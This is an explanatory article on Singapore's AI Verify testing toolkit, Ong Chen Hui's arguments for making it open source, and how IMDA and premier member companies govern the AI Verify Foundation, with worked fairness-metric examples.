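# Ong Chen Hui and the founding of the AI Verify Foundation

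## AI Verify and the launch of the Foundation in June 2023

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit for artificial intelligence systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, built it so that companies could check their own AI systems against a set of governance principles and show the results to customers, business partners and others. Companies began piloting it in May 2022. On 7 June 2023, IMDA made the code open source, which allows anyone to read, use, change and share it. IMDA also launched a not-for-profit company that day, the AI Verify Foundation ("the Foundation"), to look after the code. Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the founding members. Ong Chen Hui, a computer scientist from the cybersecurity industry, leads the IMDA group whose engineers built the toolkit, and has publicly explained why a government would give such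 a tool away.

### IMDA and Ong Chen Hui

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body that parliament creates by law and that works under a ministry. It both promotes and regulates Singapore's technology and media industries, and those aims can conflict. ATxSG's *Ng Cher Pong*, a conference profile of the man who became IMDA's chief executive in November 2025, lists "economic developer" among IMDA's four key roles. IMDA also licenses companies and writes codes of practice for them, and it calls itself a regulator on the website where it announced the pilot (IMDA, 2022). AI Verify belongs more to promotion than to regulation. No company had to use it, and the OECD's AI policy site, in *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, presented it from the start as voluntary.

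Ong is an Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA and heads its Business and Technology Group. SCAI's *Chen Hui ONG* (2025), an April 2025 biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists her in that post, as do IMDA's management page of 20 November 2025 and ATxSG's *Speakers & Moderators*, the speaker list for a technology summit in May 2026. Her group has five units, including an engineering cluster.

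Biographies differ slightly on Ong's role in AI Verify. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*, an undated profile that also names her as the Foundation's chair, she "developed" the toolkit. In SUTD's *Dr ONG Chen Hui*, an undated Singapore university profile, she describes her role more exactly as leading the engineering teams that develop the toolkit and other products, such as a large collection of recorded Singapore English.

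Before IMDA she worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, and then as chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan at Trustwave, a security company that the telecoms group Singtel owned. Her work included analysing malware, advising on security architecture and monitoring networks for attacks. She has a doctorate in computer science from the Singapore-MIT Alliance and earlier degrees from Stanford and Berkeley. She may have joined IMDA in a different post from her present one, since RSA Conference's *Ong Chen Hui* lists her as Cluster Director for Technology Development.

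### How AI Verify works

AI Verify consists of a framework document that sets out what to check and a software toolkit that runs the checks and records the answers. The framework starts from 11 principles, which IMDA took from ideas already common to the guidelines of the European Union, the OECD and Singapore.

Each principle then breaks down into criteria, procedures and metrics. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, illustrates this with explainability, which it defines as the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision and behaviour. The criteria for developers include running methods that show users what drives the model and preferring models that people can interpret to begin with. Each criterion has a procedure, such as measuring how much each input contributed to an output, or documenting the reasons and trade-offs behind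 the choice of model. Each procedure has a metric, which may be a number or simply the existence of the document.

The last piece is a threshold, the value at which a result counts as good enough. The pilot version had none. IMDA thought AI systems and testing methods were changing too quickly to set any, and planned to collect suitable values as more companies used the tool.

The checks are either technical tests, which are measurements that software runs on the model, or process checks, which are documented answers to questions about how the organisation built and manages the system. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a full copy of IMDA's launch release, lists technical tests for only three principles and process checks for all 11. The pilot had no checks of either kind for three of the principles.

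| Principle | What it concerns | Pilot, 2022 | Release, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling the people affected about the use of AI, its purpose and its limits | Process | Process |
| Explainability | Knowing which factors produce an output | Technical and process | Technical and process |
| Repeatability / reproducibility | Being able to replicate the system | Process | Process |
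| Safety | Finding and reducing known risks | Process | Process |
| Security | Cybersecurity of the system | None | Process |
| Robustness | Working despite unexpected input | Technical and process | Technical and process |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | Technical and process | Technical and process |
| Data governance | Source and quality of training data | None | Process |
| Accountability | Management oversight of development | Process | Process |
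| Human agency and oversight | Keeping people able to decide and take control | Process | Process |
| Inclusive growth, social and environmental well-being | Benefit to people and the planet | None | Process |

The technical tests examine a model from the outside, by feeding it data and checking the output. To test robustness, the software supplies unexpected inputs and measures whether the model still performs as it should. One of its methods for explainability is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and age, and the payoff is the prediction. Each input's share is its effect on the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

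Fairness is harder, because there is more than one way to measure it. The company names the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and the software compares the model's outputs with the true outcomes for each group. Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, and 800 in the first group and 500 in the second repaid their loans. A model that approves exactly the people who repaid makes no errors in either group, so it is fair by any measure that compares error rates. But it approves 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, so it is unfair by a measure that compares approval rates. AI Verify leaves the choice of measure to the user, with a "guided fairness tree" in the toolkit to help, and a process check calls for evidence that the company had a strategy for choosing.

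These measurements come from existing open-source libraries. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report lists AI Fairness 360 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox from IBM, Fairlearn from Microsoft, an explainability library from Salesforce, and SHAP. IMDA's engineers added a layer that connects the libraries to the 11 principles through a single interface and produces the report. IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, whose code the toolkit already used, later became founding members of the Foundation.

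The process checks in the June 2023 version consist of 11 checklists with a total of 85 good-practice steps. For each step, the company uploads a document that shows what it did or explains why it did not do it. The report then records whether the evidence is there, which is useful but limited. A reader can learn that a risk assessment exists, for example, but would have to read it to judge its quality.

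All of this runs on the company's own computers, so the model and its data can stay there. This made testing acceptable to companies with trade secrets or customers' personal data to protect. It also means that the company chooses the test data, the sensitive attributes and the fairness measure, and decides whether anyone else sees the report. An outside firm can run the toolkit too, but the pilot relied on self-testing. IMDA said that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. Data Protection Report's lawyers valued it as a record of how careful a company had been, which the company could later use to account for its decisions.

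In 2023 the toolkit was also limited to testing two common types of models that learn from examples with known answers. These were classification models, which sort cases into categories, such as whether a borrower will default, and regression models, which predict a number, such as the price of a flat. The data had to be tabular (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) or images, and the toolkit could handle most but not all such datasets.

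AI Verify could not test generative AI, which produces new text or pictures. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page from around early 2024, states that "AI Verify cannot test Generative AI/LLMs" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). One reason is probably that the fairness test needs a correct answer to compare each output with, and a chatbot's reply to an open question usually has none.

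### From pilot to Foundation

Singapore had been giving companies voluntary guidance on AI since January 2019, when it published its Model AI Governance Framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysts connect its move from guidance to testing with the European Commission's February 2020 plans for binding AI rules, which looked likely to apply to some companies outside Europe. Singapore kept its own approach voluntary, but its officials saw that companies would increasingly have to demonstrate good practice in several markets with different rules.

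IMDA developed AI Verify with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, and consulted companies as it went. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) counts ten that had tested the tool or commented on it before the pilot:

- Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft
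- DBS Bank and Standard Chartered Bank
- Singapore Airlines
- NCS, an IT company in the Singtel group, together with the Land Transport Authority
- UCARE.AI and X0PA.AI, two smaller AI companies

Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the pilot on 25 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. The ministry called the tool a "minimum viable product", meaning it had just enough features for early users to try it and give feedback. Companies that signed up could run it on their own systems, share the reports with others and influence what IMDA built next. IMDA later reported that the pilot had "attracted the interest" of over 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi, IBM and the Swiss bank UBS. That figure may include companies that did not complete a test.

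Teo also launched the Foundation, on 7 June 2023, at an AI conference during the Asia Tech x Singapore event. Until then, only companies in the pilot could get the toolkit. Now its code was on the software-sharing site GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* note that this licence also lets other companies build the toolkit into their own systems. Ong's best-known argument for the change, in GovInsider's *Why Singapore’s approach to ethical AI embraces open source*, was that a tool for making AI transparent should itself be transparent. At the launch, Teo said that government could not manage the risks of AI alone and needed the private sector's expertise.

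The Foundation began with seven premier members, the top tier, whose role was to guide its strategy and product plans:

- IMDA
- Aicadium, an AI company that belongs to Temasek, Singapore's state investment company
- Google
- IBM
- Microsoft
- Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software and is itself part of IBM
- Salesforce

Below them were the general members, including Adobe, DBS, Meta, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. There were probably about 60 in the first days, though copies of the launch release differ. Microsoft's copy says "more than 50", while AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), which carries the date of the launch, says "more than 60", as does IMDA's later page. In the Straits Times the day after the launch, Chia (2023), in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, put the Foundation as a whole at "at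 least 60" companies.

Of the ten organisations consulted before the pilot, Google and Microsoft joined the Foundation as premier members, and DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines joined as general members. IBM, also a premier member, had shown interest in the pilot. The launch-day statements in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* make it fairly clear that some founders also had a business reason to join. Liu Feng-Yuan of Aicadium wrote that the company was committed to independent laboratories for testing AI, and Colin Tan of IBM said that IBM supported AI Verify in the AI governance platform it sells.

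IMDA gave the Foundation three aims: to gather a community that would contribute to testing tools and standards, to offer a "neutral platform" for sharing ideas about testing and governing AI, and to persuade more organisations to test AI. The platform was to be a company wholly owned by IMDA, according to SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025), a biography of the Foundation's executive director at the time.

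On the day of the launch, IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper on generative AI. It named six risks: mistakes and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), breaches of privacy and confidentiality, disinformation and other harmful uses, copyright disputes, built-in bias, and the difficulty of keeping AI in line with human values. The paper proposed building on existing governance principles, with work on accountability, data, model development, outside evaluation, long-term safety and public benefit. Singapore had no plans for a general AI law at the time.

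The toolkit that IMDA released the same day could not test a chatbot for any of those six risks. Among other things, IMDA wanted the open-source community to close this gap. The Foundation's first toolkit for language-model applications, Project Moonshot, came out in May 2024.

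## Ong Chen Hui's case for an open-source testing tool

Ong explained at a media roundtable why IMDA had made AI Verify open source. The fullest account of her remarks is an article in GovInsider, a news site about technology in government. Red Hat wrote the article, which GovInsider marks "PARTNER" in its list of the company's articles. Red Hat sells open-source software and was a founding member of the Foundation, so it had a commercial interest in the case Ong was making. The article quotes her directly on transparency, fairness and the spread of technical knowledge, but only paraphrases her comparisons with cybersecurity and seat belts.

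The article is undated but most likely from late 2023. It mentions Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and gives the Foundation's membership as more than 90 companies, the same figure that Teo (2023) gave on 16 November in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s virtual interview at the 4th European AI Alliance Assembly*. Guna Chellappan, who runs Red Hat in Singapore, said that IMDA began working with the company "last year" on open-sourcing AI Verify. If the article is from 2023, that work began in 2022, well before the code became public. Red Hat was also going to help IMDA organise the open-source projects, and their work with outside developers had only just begun.

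Two years earlier, when IMDA was still developing the testing framework, Ong had described its purpose in an interview with Liew (2021), *Dr Ong Chen Hui, Cluster Director, Biztech Group & Chairman*. She said it should give consumers and others "verifiable proof that the AI functions as claimed", but did not mention open source.

### Transparency

Ong's first argument for open source was consistency. She said it would be "ironic" to ask people to trust a toolkit for encouraging transparency in AI "when the tool itself is not transparent". Chellappan had made a similar point on launch day, writing in the members' statements IMDA published that open source could help produce testing frameworks that are "transparent, responsibly developed and trusted by the community".

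*PASTA* (2026), a paper on software for checking whether AI systems comply with policies, notes that companies selling AI governance platforms typically keep the inner workings confidential. Their customers get a score and have to trust the vendor's account of how the software calculated it. With AI Verify, anyone with the skill can look up which inputs the software altered to test robustness and which formula produced the score, and can propose a correction if the formula is wrong.

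A correct calculation can still be misleading, though. Suppose a lender tests its model on 9,000 past loans and leaves out 1,000 from the region where the model does worst. The software will calculate the score correctly, and nobody could discover the omission by reading the code. The lender could also try several fairness measures and share only the most flattering result, or run an altered copy of the software, since anyone may change open-source code. An outsider would need access to the model and the data to catch any of this, and AI Verify lets companies keep both private.

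The organisers of a later session at ATxSummit listed four conditions for credible testing: it must be suited to the context, transparent, independently verifiable and regularly updated. Ong's arguments for open source cover every condition except independent verification, which requires a tester who does not answer to the company. Ong's 2021 goal of "verifiable proof" therefore requires more than open code.

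Harish Pillay, the Foundation's community manager, acknowledged this limit in a podcast he recorded with Womersley Smith for the law firm Reed Smith, probably in mid-2024. He said that the toolkit produces a report and the developer decides what to do about it. He also thought that an organisation that sets a standard should not certify others against it, and he hoped a separate body would use the Foundation's tools to certify AI systems.

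On 18 May 2026, Teo announced the Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme to recognise competent outside testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). According to the Foundation's FAQs, accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only technical testing, not auditing how a company manages its AI or monitoring a system after the test. The programme helps companies that want an outside test to find a competent firm, but does not oblige any company to have one.

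Outside checks have weaknesses too. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) examine cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about an AI system without full access to it. They argue that these methods depend on unexamined assumptions, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and can make people trust the results too much. A toolkit that the developer runs alone probably leaves at least as much room for dishonesty.

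### Tests for different sectors

Ong said that AI Verify's flexible architecture lets outsiders plug in the technical tests and report templates that their own fields need, from healthcare to finance. For example, a general accuracy test of a model that looks for tumours in medical scans counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one error each. A doctor would usually consider the missed tumour far worse, so a hospital could add a test that gives it more weight.

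Finance offers the clearest example of this. Since April 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation, the toolkit has included Veritas, which helps financial institutions meet the testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank. So Ong was right that the toolkit could include tests for a particular industry. But Veritas is weaker evidence that outsiders will supply them, because MAS, another public body, led its development. It was also added almost two years after the code became public.

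In 2025 IMDA and the Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of technical testing on generative AI applications. TechNode Global reported that the pilot found risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and that it is hard to choose the right tests for a given case. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. An open architecture makes it easier to add a test for a hospital, but someone who understands the hospital has to decide what the test should measure.

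In the launch release that AAP carried, IMDA said it had built AI Verify so that organisations could demonstrate responsible AI "through standardised tests". If every bank and hospital adds its own tests, their reports become harder to compare, which works against that aim. One set of tests for each industry, as with Veritas, may be a reasonable compromise.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

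Ong also drew on her years in cybersecurity. She said many of that field's toolkits are open source, and their communities update them as new threats emerge.

This works in security. Suppose criminals start sending a new kind of malicious file, and a bank's security team writes a rule that detects it. If the team adds the rule to a shared scanner, other specialists can check and improve it, and the bank benefits from the rules they write in return. The bank loses little by sharing, since banks do not usually compete on detecting malware. The team also finds out fairly quickly whether the rule works, because criminals keep sending the files. This depends on having many skilled users with a reason to contribute.

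Many people in AI are used to working this way. Pillay said that today's AI could not have happened without open-source tools such as TensorFlow, a software library for building models. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists several open-source toolkits for testing fairness, including the IBM and Microsoft libraries that AI Verify uses. But according to the same paper, developing another may not make financial sense because so many free tools already exist. The paper describes government funding as a significant incentive for a project to build one in India.

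Testing firms do have a reason to contribute. Resaro, a premier member that tests AI systems for other companies, says it is helping to update the AI Verify toolkit, and it stands to gain if more companies take testing seriously. A company that only uses the toolkit has less to gain and may not want to reveal its failures. If it writes a new test because its hiring model failed with older applicants, publishing the test could draw attention to the failure. Feedback is also slower, because a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the model was at fault.

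Criminals can study an open security tool to learn how to evade it. Similarly, AI developers can tune a model to pass a published test without improving it more generally. Regular updates reduce both problems, so an open testing tool needs active contributors even more than a closed one does.

### Seat belts

Ong also compared AI testing toolkits to seat belts. Ordinary seat belts suit many vehicles travelling at different speeds, but a racing car needs a special harness, and different AI applications likewise need their own tests. Ong argued that companies will feel comfortable adopting AI faster once those tests are in place to protect users. The Singapore government had used this image before, when Teo (2023) said in her launch speech, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference*, that "brakes, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags" can give road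 users confidence.

Companies at the time, particularly in highly regulated industries like banking, were mostly using AI to help their own staff with tasks such as writing. Ong expected them to hesitate to offer AI products to the public without access to suitable tests. They would need to check, for instance, that an application could handle the diversity and local context of each country where they operated.

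This is plausible, since a bank's managers might approve a public chatbot more readily if they could see how it performed in tests. But Red Hat's article has no figures on how many companies were holding back for this reason, and cost or legal liability could also have deterred them. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* cites an Accenture finding that only 35% of consumers worldwide trust how organisations are using AI. That suggests companies have a trust problem, but it doesn't show that a test report would solve it.

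The comparison is also loose. A seat belt protects a passenger directly, while an AI test, like a crash test, only produces information, and someone still has to fix any problems it reveals. Most countries require drivers to wear seat belts, whereas AI Verify was voluntary, and regulators had not yet settled which safeguards AI should have.

Companies could buy the same reassurance from a closed product. The main advantage of open source here is that small companies can run the tests without paying for a licence. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce made a similar point at the launch, saying the open-source approach would "create a level playing field for all".

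### Shared science and separate rules

Ong wanted companies to be able to use AI Verify in countries with different AI rules. She proposed that researchers develop common ways to test AI, while each country's regulators decide what to require. For example, she said that regulators may think about fairness differently, but that in testing science a system is fair if its accuracy for one demographic group is "similar to the accuracy for another".

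Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 450 | 400 |
| Qualified but rejected | 50 | 100 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 500 |
| Unqualified but approved | 50 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |
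| **Qualified applicants wrongly rejected** | **10%** | **20%** |

The model makes 100 mistakes in each group, so it is fair by Ong's definition. But a qualified applicant in group B is twice as likely to be turned down as one in group A, because half the mistakes in group A favour the applicant and none in group B do. This difference doesn't show up in the model's accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally.

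Other common measures, which *A five-layer framework for AI governance* lists, would reveal the gap:

- **Statistical parity** compares overall approval rates, which are 50% in group A and 40% in group B.
- **Equal opportunity** compares approval rates among qualified applicants, which are 90% and 80%.
- **Equalized odds** makes that comparison and also compares approval rates among unqualified applicants, which are 10% and 0%.

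Researchers in any country can calculate all of these measures and get the same numbers, but they can't calculate which measure matters most. A regulator concerned with access to credit would probably look at wrongful rejections, while one concerned with bad loans might care more about wrongful approvals. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a decision about values, which Ong herself assigned to regulators. By defining fairness as equal accuracy, she treated part of that decision as a scientific one.

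She may have meant "accuracy" loosely, since she went on to say that AI should not do very well for one demographic and poorly for the rest, which fits any of these measures. But then what counts as doing well is not yet scientifically settled. The toolkit handles this better than her definition because it offers several measures and lets the user choose.

Her broader point about sharing test methods has held up fairly well. In November 2023 Teo said that Singapore and the United States had mapped AI Verify to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The mapping shows which parts of the two correspond, so a company can reuse some of its work. In 2025 IMDA said that an enhanced version of the AI Verify framework covered the risks of generative AI and aligned with NIST's standards, though neither step obliges a regulator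 abroad to accept an AI Verify report.

The Foundation also helped develop a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with MLCommons, an international industry and academic association. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper introducing the benchmark, reports that the Foundation is leading the effort to include Chinese. The need for that work shows that a test's method can be easier to reuse in other places than its content. For example, one of the Foundation's sample questions for language models asks whether nasi lemak, a Malay dish, is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. Testers anywhere can use true-or-false questions, but this one is mainly useful for an application that serves people in or near Singapore.

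### Who knows how to build the models

Ong's last argument was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. She said the knowledge needed to build them should not be limited to a few countries or big companies. One approach was for countries to develop their own, as the United Arab Emirates had done. According to Red Hat's article, open models such as Llama 2 may be easier to check against governance principles, but big companies could still dominate because the market is so hard to enter.

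This is a reason to spread knowledge about building AI, but publishing a testing tool does little to spread it. People who study AI Verify's code can learn how to test a model, but not how to train one. They may not need an open model for testing either, because AI Verify tests models from the outside. Having the model itself allows closer inspection, but some important information may still be missing. Pillay noted that developers can publish a model without revealing its training data, and complained that some call their products open source while restricting how people may use them.

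Singapore acted on the concern by setting up a S$70 million programme to develop language models. Ong said in the announcement by A*STAR, the government research agency, that investing in talent and in models for regional languages would encourage companies to work together across borders. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, names the programme's two models as SEA-LION and MERaLiON.

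SEA-LION is open source, and regional partners contributed data to it. Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, said that developers in Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and elsewhere had downloaded it more than 200,000 times. The downloads suggest that people want to use the model, but those who built it probably gained far more of the knowledge Ong had in mind than those who downloaded it.

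### The government's reasons

IMDA's official reason for involving outsiders was more practical than Ong's argument about transparency. In the launch release, IMDA said that AI testing technologies were "still nascent" and that it needed to "crowd in" the best expertise from industry and research. The AI Verify Foundation still gives this reason and adds that AI testing has "significant gaps".

Teo's best-known line from the launch, that "the government cannot do it alone", was about more than testing, as she had just set out plans for government to lead in adopting AI, for training people in AI skills, and for deploying AI responsibly. Of AI Verify, she said that developers, researchers and companies selling AI products could all use and contribute to the toolkit, which would lead to "new and better testing tools".

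Testing is still immature, which is a good reason to seek help but also to be careful. If many companies adopt an early toolkit, they may come to treat weak tests as the standard. IMDA reduced this risk by declining to set pass marks in the pilot.

IMDA could also have obtained much of this expertise without publishing the code. It had already shared the toolkit privately with companies in the pilot, and could have invited more companies and universities on the same terms. Publication brings in people whom IMDA would not have thought to invite, so on this reasoning its value depends on how many of them contribute. Ong's transparency argument holds even if no outsiders contribute, because a customer or regulator could still check how AI Verify calculates a score.

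## Who controls the Foundation

The Foundation aims to provide a "neutral platform", which could mean neutral between rival companies, between companies and the government, or between the AI industry and the people its products affect. Companies have most of the votes on the committee that guides the Foundation, according to its Membership Charter. But IMDA owns the Foundation, so it probably has the final say.

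### The Governing Committee

Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee, and these representatives elect a chair. General members are not entitled to a seat. The chair may appoint other people to the committee, who could come from universities or smaller companies, but they cannot vote.

The AI Verify Foundation lists nine premier members in its FAQs: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. IMDA therefore has one vote in nine. The committee tries to reach consensus, but the charter also sets voting rules. The numbers below assume that everyone present votes and that the chair has a separate vote only to break a tie.

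| | Rule | With nine premier members |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all representatives | 6 must attend |
| Vote at a meeting | Majority | 4 votes if six attend, 5 if all nine attend |
| Electronic vote | Majority of all representatives | 5 votes |
| Tied vote | Chair has a casting vote | 3 votes and the chair's casting vote, if six attend |
| Change to the charter | Two-thirds of all representatives | 6 votes |

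A decision can therefore pass with the support of fewer than half the premier members. IMDA cannot block a decision alone, and the eight companies could rewrite the charter against its wishes. Red Hat is part of IBM, so one corporate group has two votes to IMDA's one, and the charter has no rule against this.

IMDA may have more influence on the Governing Committee than its single vote gives it. Ong is an IMDA executive, and if her title of chair of the Foundation means that she chairs the committee, she could break ties and choose the non-voting representatives.

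The committee's powers are fairly weak, however. It mostly provides "guidance" on strategy, product plans and membership, and promotes the Foundation. It is also responsible for "setting the direction" of product plans, but not of strategy or membership. Companies' influence is therefore probably strongest over which tests the Foundation develops next. The charter gives them no power over the budget, the staff or the choice of the company's directors.

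The charter also allows for a technical committee, which could give outside engineers a formal role. The Governing Committee is to form it "at an appropriate time" and decide who sits on it and what it does. The Foundation's FAQs and About page don't mention a technical committee, so it may not exist yet.

Governing Committee meetings are confidential by default, though the committee may invite observers or hold open meetings. Confidentiality may help companies talk frankly about weaknesses in their products, but it fits poorly with Ong's argument from transparency. If the toolkit lacks a particular test, anyone can see that from the code, but they cannot see whether the engineers ran out of time or a premier member argued against it.

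### IMDA's ownership

The Foundation is a "wholly owned subsidiary" of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. scam.sg's *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, a business profile with company registration data, lists it as a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 31 May 2023, a week before the launch.

A company of this kind normally has no shares. Instead, its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it closes with debts. They usually choose the directors and can change the constitution, which sets out how the company works. "Wholly owned" presumably means that IMDA is the only member.

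Premier and general members get their rights from the agreements they sign with the Foundation. According to a footnote to the charter, they are not members of the company under its constitution and do not have the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to a company's members.

IMDA can therefore probably overrule the committee, although this is an inference from the company's legal form. Suppose six companies win a vote to develop tests for hiring software next year, but IMDA wants tests for chatbots. If the vote counts only as guidance, the directors could choose chatbots anyway. If the directors sided with the companies, IMDA could probably replace them. The companies could amend the charter in response, but not the constitution. Their strongest response would be to leave, which would deprive the Foundation of their expertise and the credibility of their names.

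The constitution might limit IMDA's power, for example by reserving some decisions for the committee. But the Foundation's page about itself does not include the constitution, the accounts or the directors' names, and scam.sg's profile gives only the number of officers (eight). It is unclear how many directors work for IMDA or how much of the Foundation's money comes from IMDA.

The two organisations seem hard to separate in daily work. CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) describes the Foundation's former executive director as having worked "at" IMDA, and the OECD's AI policy site classifies him under "Government". The Foundation's FAQs often refer to "IMDA/AIVF" (AIVF is the Foundation) as if it were a single body, and one answer uses the phrase "IMDA/AIVF or other regulator".

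That answer concerns the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which matches companies using generative AI with firms that can test it. Singapore's other regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a company can keep them out. That could reassure a bank that does not want its supervisor to see early test results. It is harder for a company to keep out IMDA, which helps run the programme.

### What the licences protect

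The licences limit the power of both IMDA and the committee. Under the charter, the Foundation accepts and releases code under the Apache 2.0 licence and publishes the toolkit's technical documentation under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. The documentation licence lets anyone copy, adapt and share the text, even commercially, if they credit the source.

The Apache licence permanently gives similar freedom with the code. It also covers any patents that contributors hold on the code they supply, though a user who sues over patents in the software loses that protection. Each contributor signs a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The charter calls for a process that also binds outside contributors and their employers to the licence, which makes it harder for an employer to demand the code back later.

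If IMDA closed the Foundation, or the committee dropped the fairness tests, a university could take the last public version of the software and continue developing it independently, which programmers call forking. It would need to keep the copyright notices and mark the files it changed. It would probably also need a new name, because the Apache licence does not cover trademarks.

The threat of a fork gives IMDA and the premier members a reason to listen to users, but perhaps not a strong one. A fork would start without IMDA's engineers, its contacts with foreign regulators or the Foundation's member companies. The licences also protect only what the Foundation has already released. The charter requires future code to be open, but six representatives can change that rule.

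Companies benefit from the same freedom. The charter confirms that a member owns any intellectual property it creates using the Foundation's code. IBM, for example, could add to the toolkit for its own AI governance platform and keep those additions private.

### Why companies joined, and who has left

Most of the premier members' statements that IMDA published at the launch were about trust and the public good. Michaela Browning, who led Google's government affairs and public policy in the region, wrote that the Foundation would promote transparency and accountability and help make AI fair and safe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Singapore government for creating practical resources. Baxter wrote that companies like Salesforce must work with government and society to make AI safe and inclusive as well as capable. Only IBM and Aicadium clearly linked the Foundation to their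 own products or services.

Companies had little reason to discuss their commercial interests in a government press release, but some general members have been more open about theirs in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*. BGA, which promotes contact between regulators and businesses, described the Foundation as a chance for companies "to shape the way AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed". Amdocs, which sells technology to banks, planned to include the toolkit in its services and take it to customers in Europe and the United States. Bureau Veritas, a testing company, wanted to work with regulators on "industry-ready standards".

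These motives can lead to good work. A company that sells testing needs customers to trust the tests, and one that expects regulation has a reason to help make it workable. But a company may also want tests it can pass cheaply.

The premier tier has grown from seven members to nine since the launch. Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce have stayed. AWS, Dell and Resaro have joined, and Aicadium has become a general member. Aicadium's current statement is almost identical to its 2023 statement, but without the word "premier". Resaro calls itself a "founding and premier member", although it was not among the seven that the AI Verify Foundation named at the launch.

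These changes have probably moved the committee slightly further from the state. IMDA's share of the votes fell from one in seven to one in nine, assuming each premier member also had one vote at the start. Aicadium, which belongs to the state investor Temasek, gave up its seat. These changes matter less if IMDA can overrule the committee.

### How neutral the platform is

The best argument for this design is that it combines a public owner with companies that understand the technology. The minister responsible for IMDA answers to parliament, so citizens have some way to hold the Foundation's owner to account, which they would not have if Google or Microsoft owned it.

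No single company controls the Foundation. AWS, Google and Microsoft compete to sell AI services, so each has a reason to object if another tries to bias a test in its own favour. Their engineers also know a good deal about how models fail in practice. Because testing with AI Verify is voluntary, the committee cannot force a smaller competitor to take a test that suits the large companies.

But rivals can also share interests. All eight companies sell AI products, supporting technology or testing services. Suppose a consumer group wants a test of how often customer-service chatbots wrongly refuse refunds. Several premier members sell the models behind such chatbots and might prefer the engineers to work on something else. If the engineers did, the test would never be built, and those members would not need to tamper with any scores.

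The consumer group could become a general member, but without a vote. The charter doesn't bar it from applying for premier membership, but no seat is reserved for civil society, researchers or people harmed by AI systems. Nine organisations hold all the votes. At the launch, Chia reported Baxter's view that the Foundation would improve representation by not relying on "the same handful of individuals", which may be true of its wider discussions.

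Resaro's seat on the Governing Committee raises a possible conflict of interest, because the Foundation now accredits firms that, like Resaro, test AI systems. The charter gives the committee no part in judging applications but lets it advise on strategy, which could include what the Foundation requires of Resaro's competitors. The charter has no rule about conflicts of interest, though the membership agreements might.

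IMDA could act as a counterweight to the companies, but it must also promote their industry, and it works closely with some of them outside the Foundation. IMDA's 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, lists people from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce on its advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that IMDA and Microsoft announced a partnership on AI safety in June 2026. These ties are a sensible way to get expertise, but they may make IMDA reluctant to overrule the companies on behalf of the public.

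Because IMDA owns the Foundation, a foreign regulator could reasonably see it as part of the Singapore government. A company might also worry about revealing a product's flaws to a body that belongs to a regulator, even though the toolkit runs on the company's own computers.

The Foundation's claim to neutrality is therefore strongest regarding rival companies. It is weak regarding government, and weaker still regarding people outside the industry, who have no guaranteed vote. Reserving some votes for them and publishing minutes would help, and neither would require IMDA to give up ownership.

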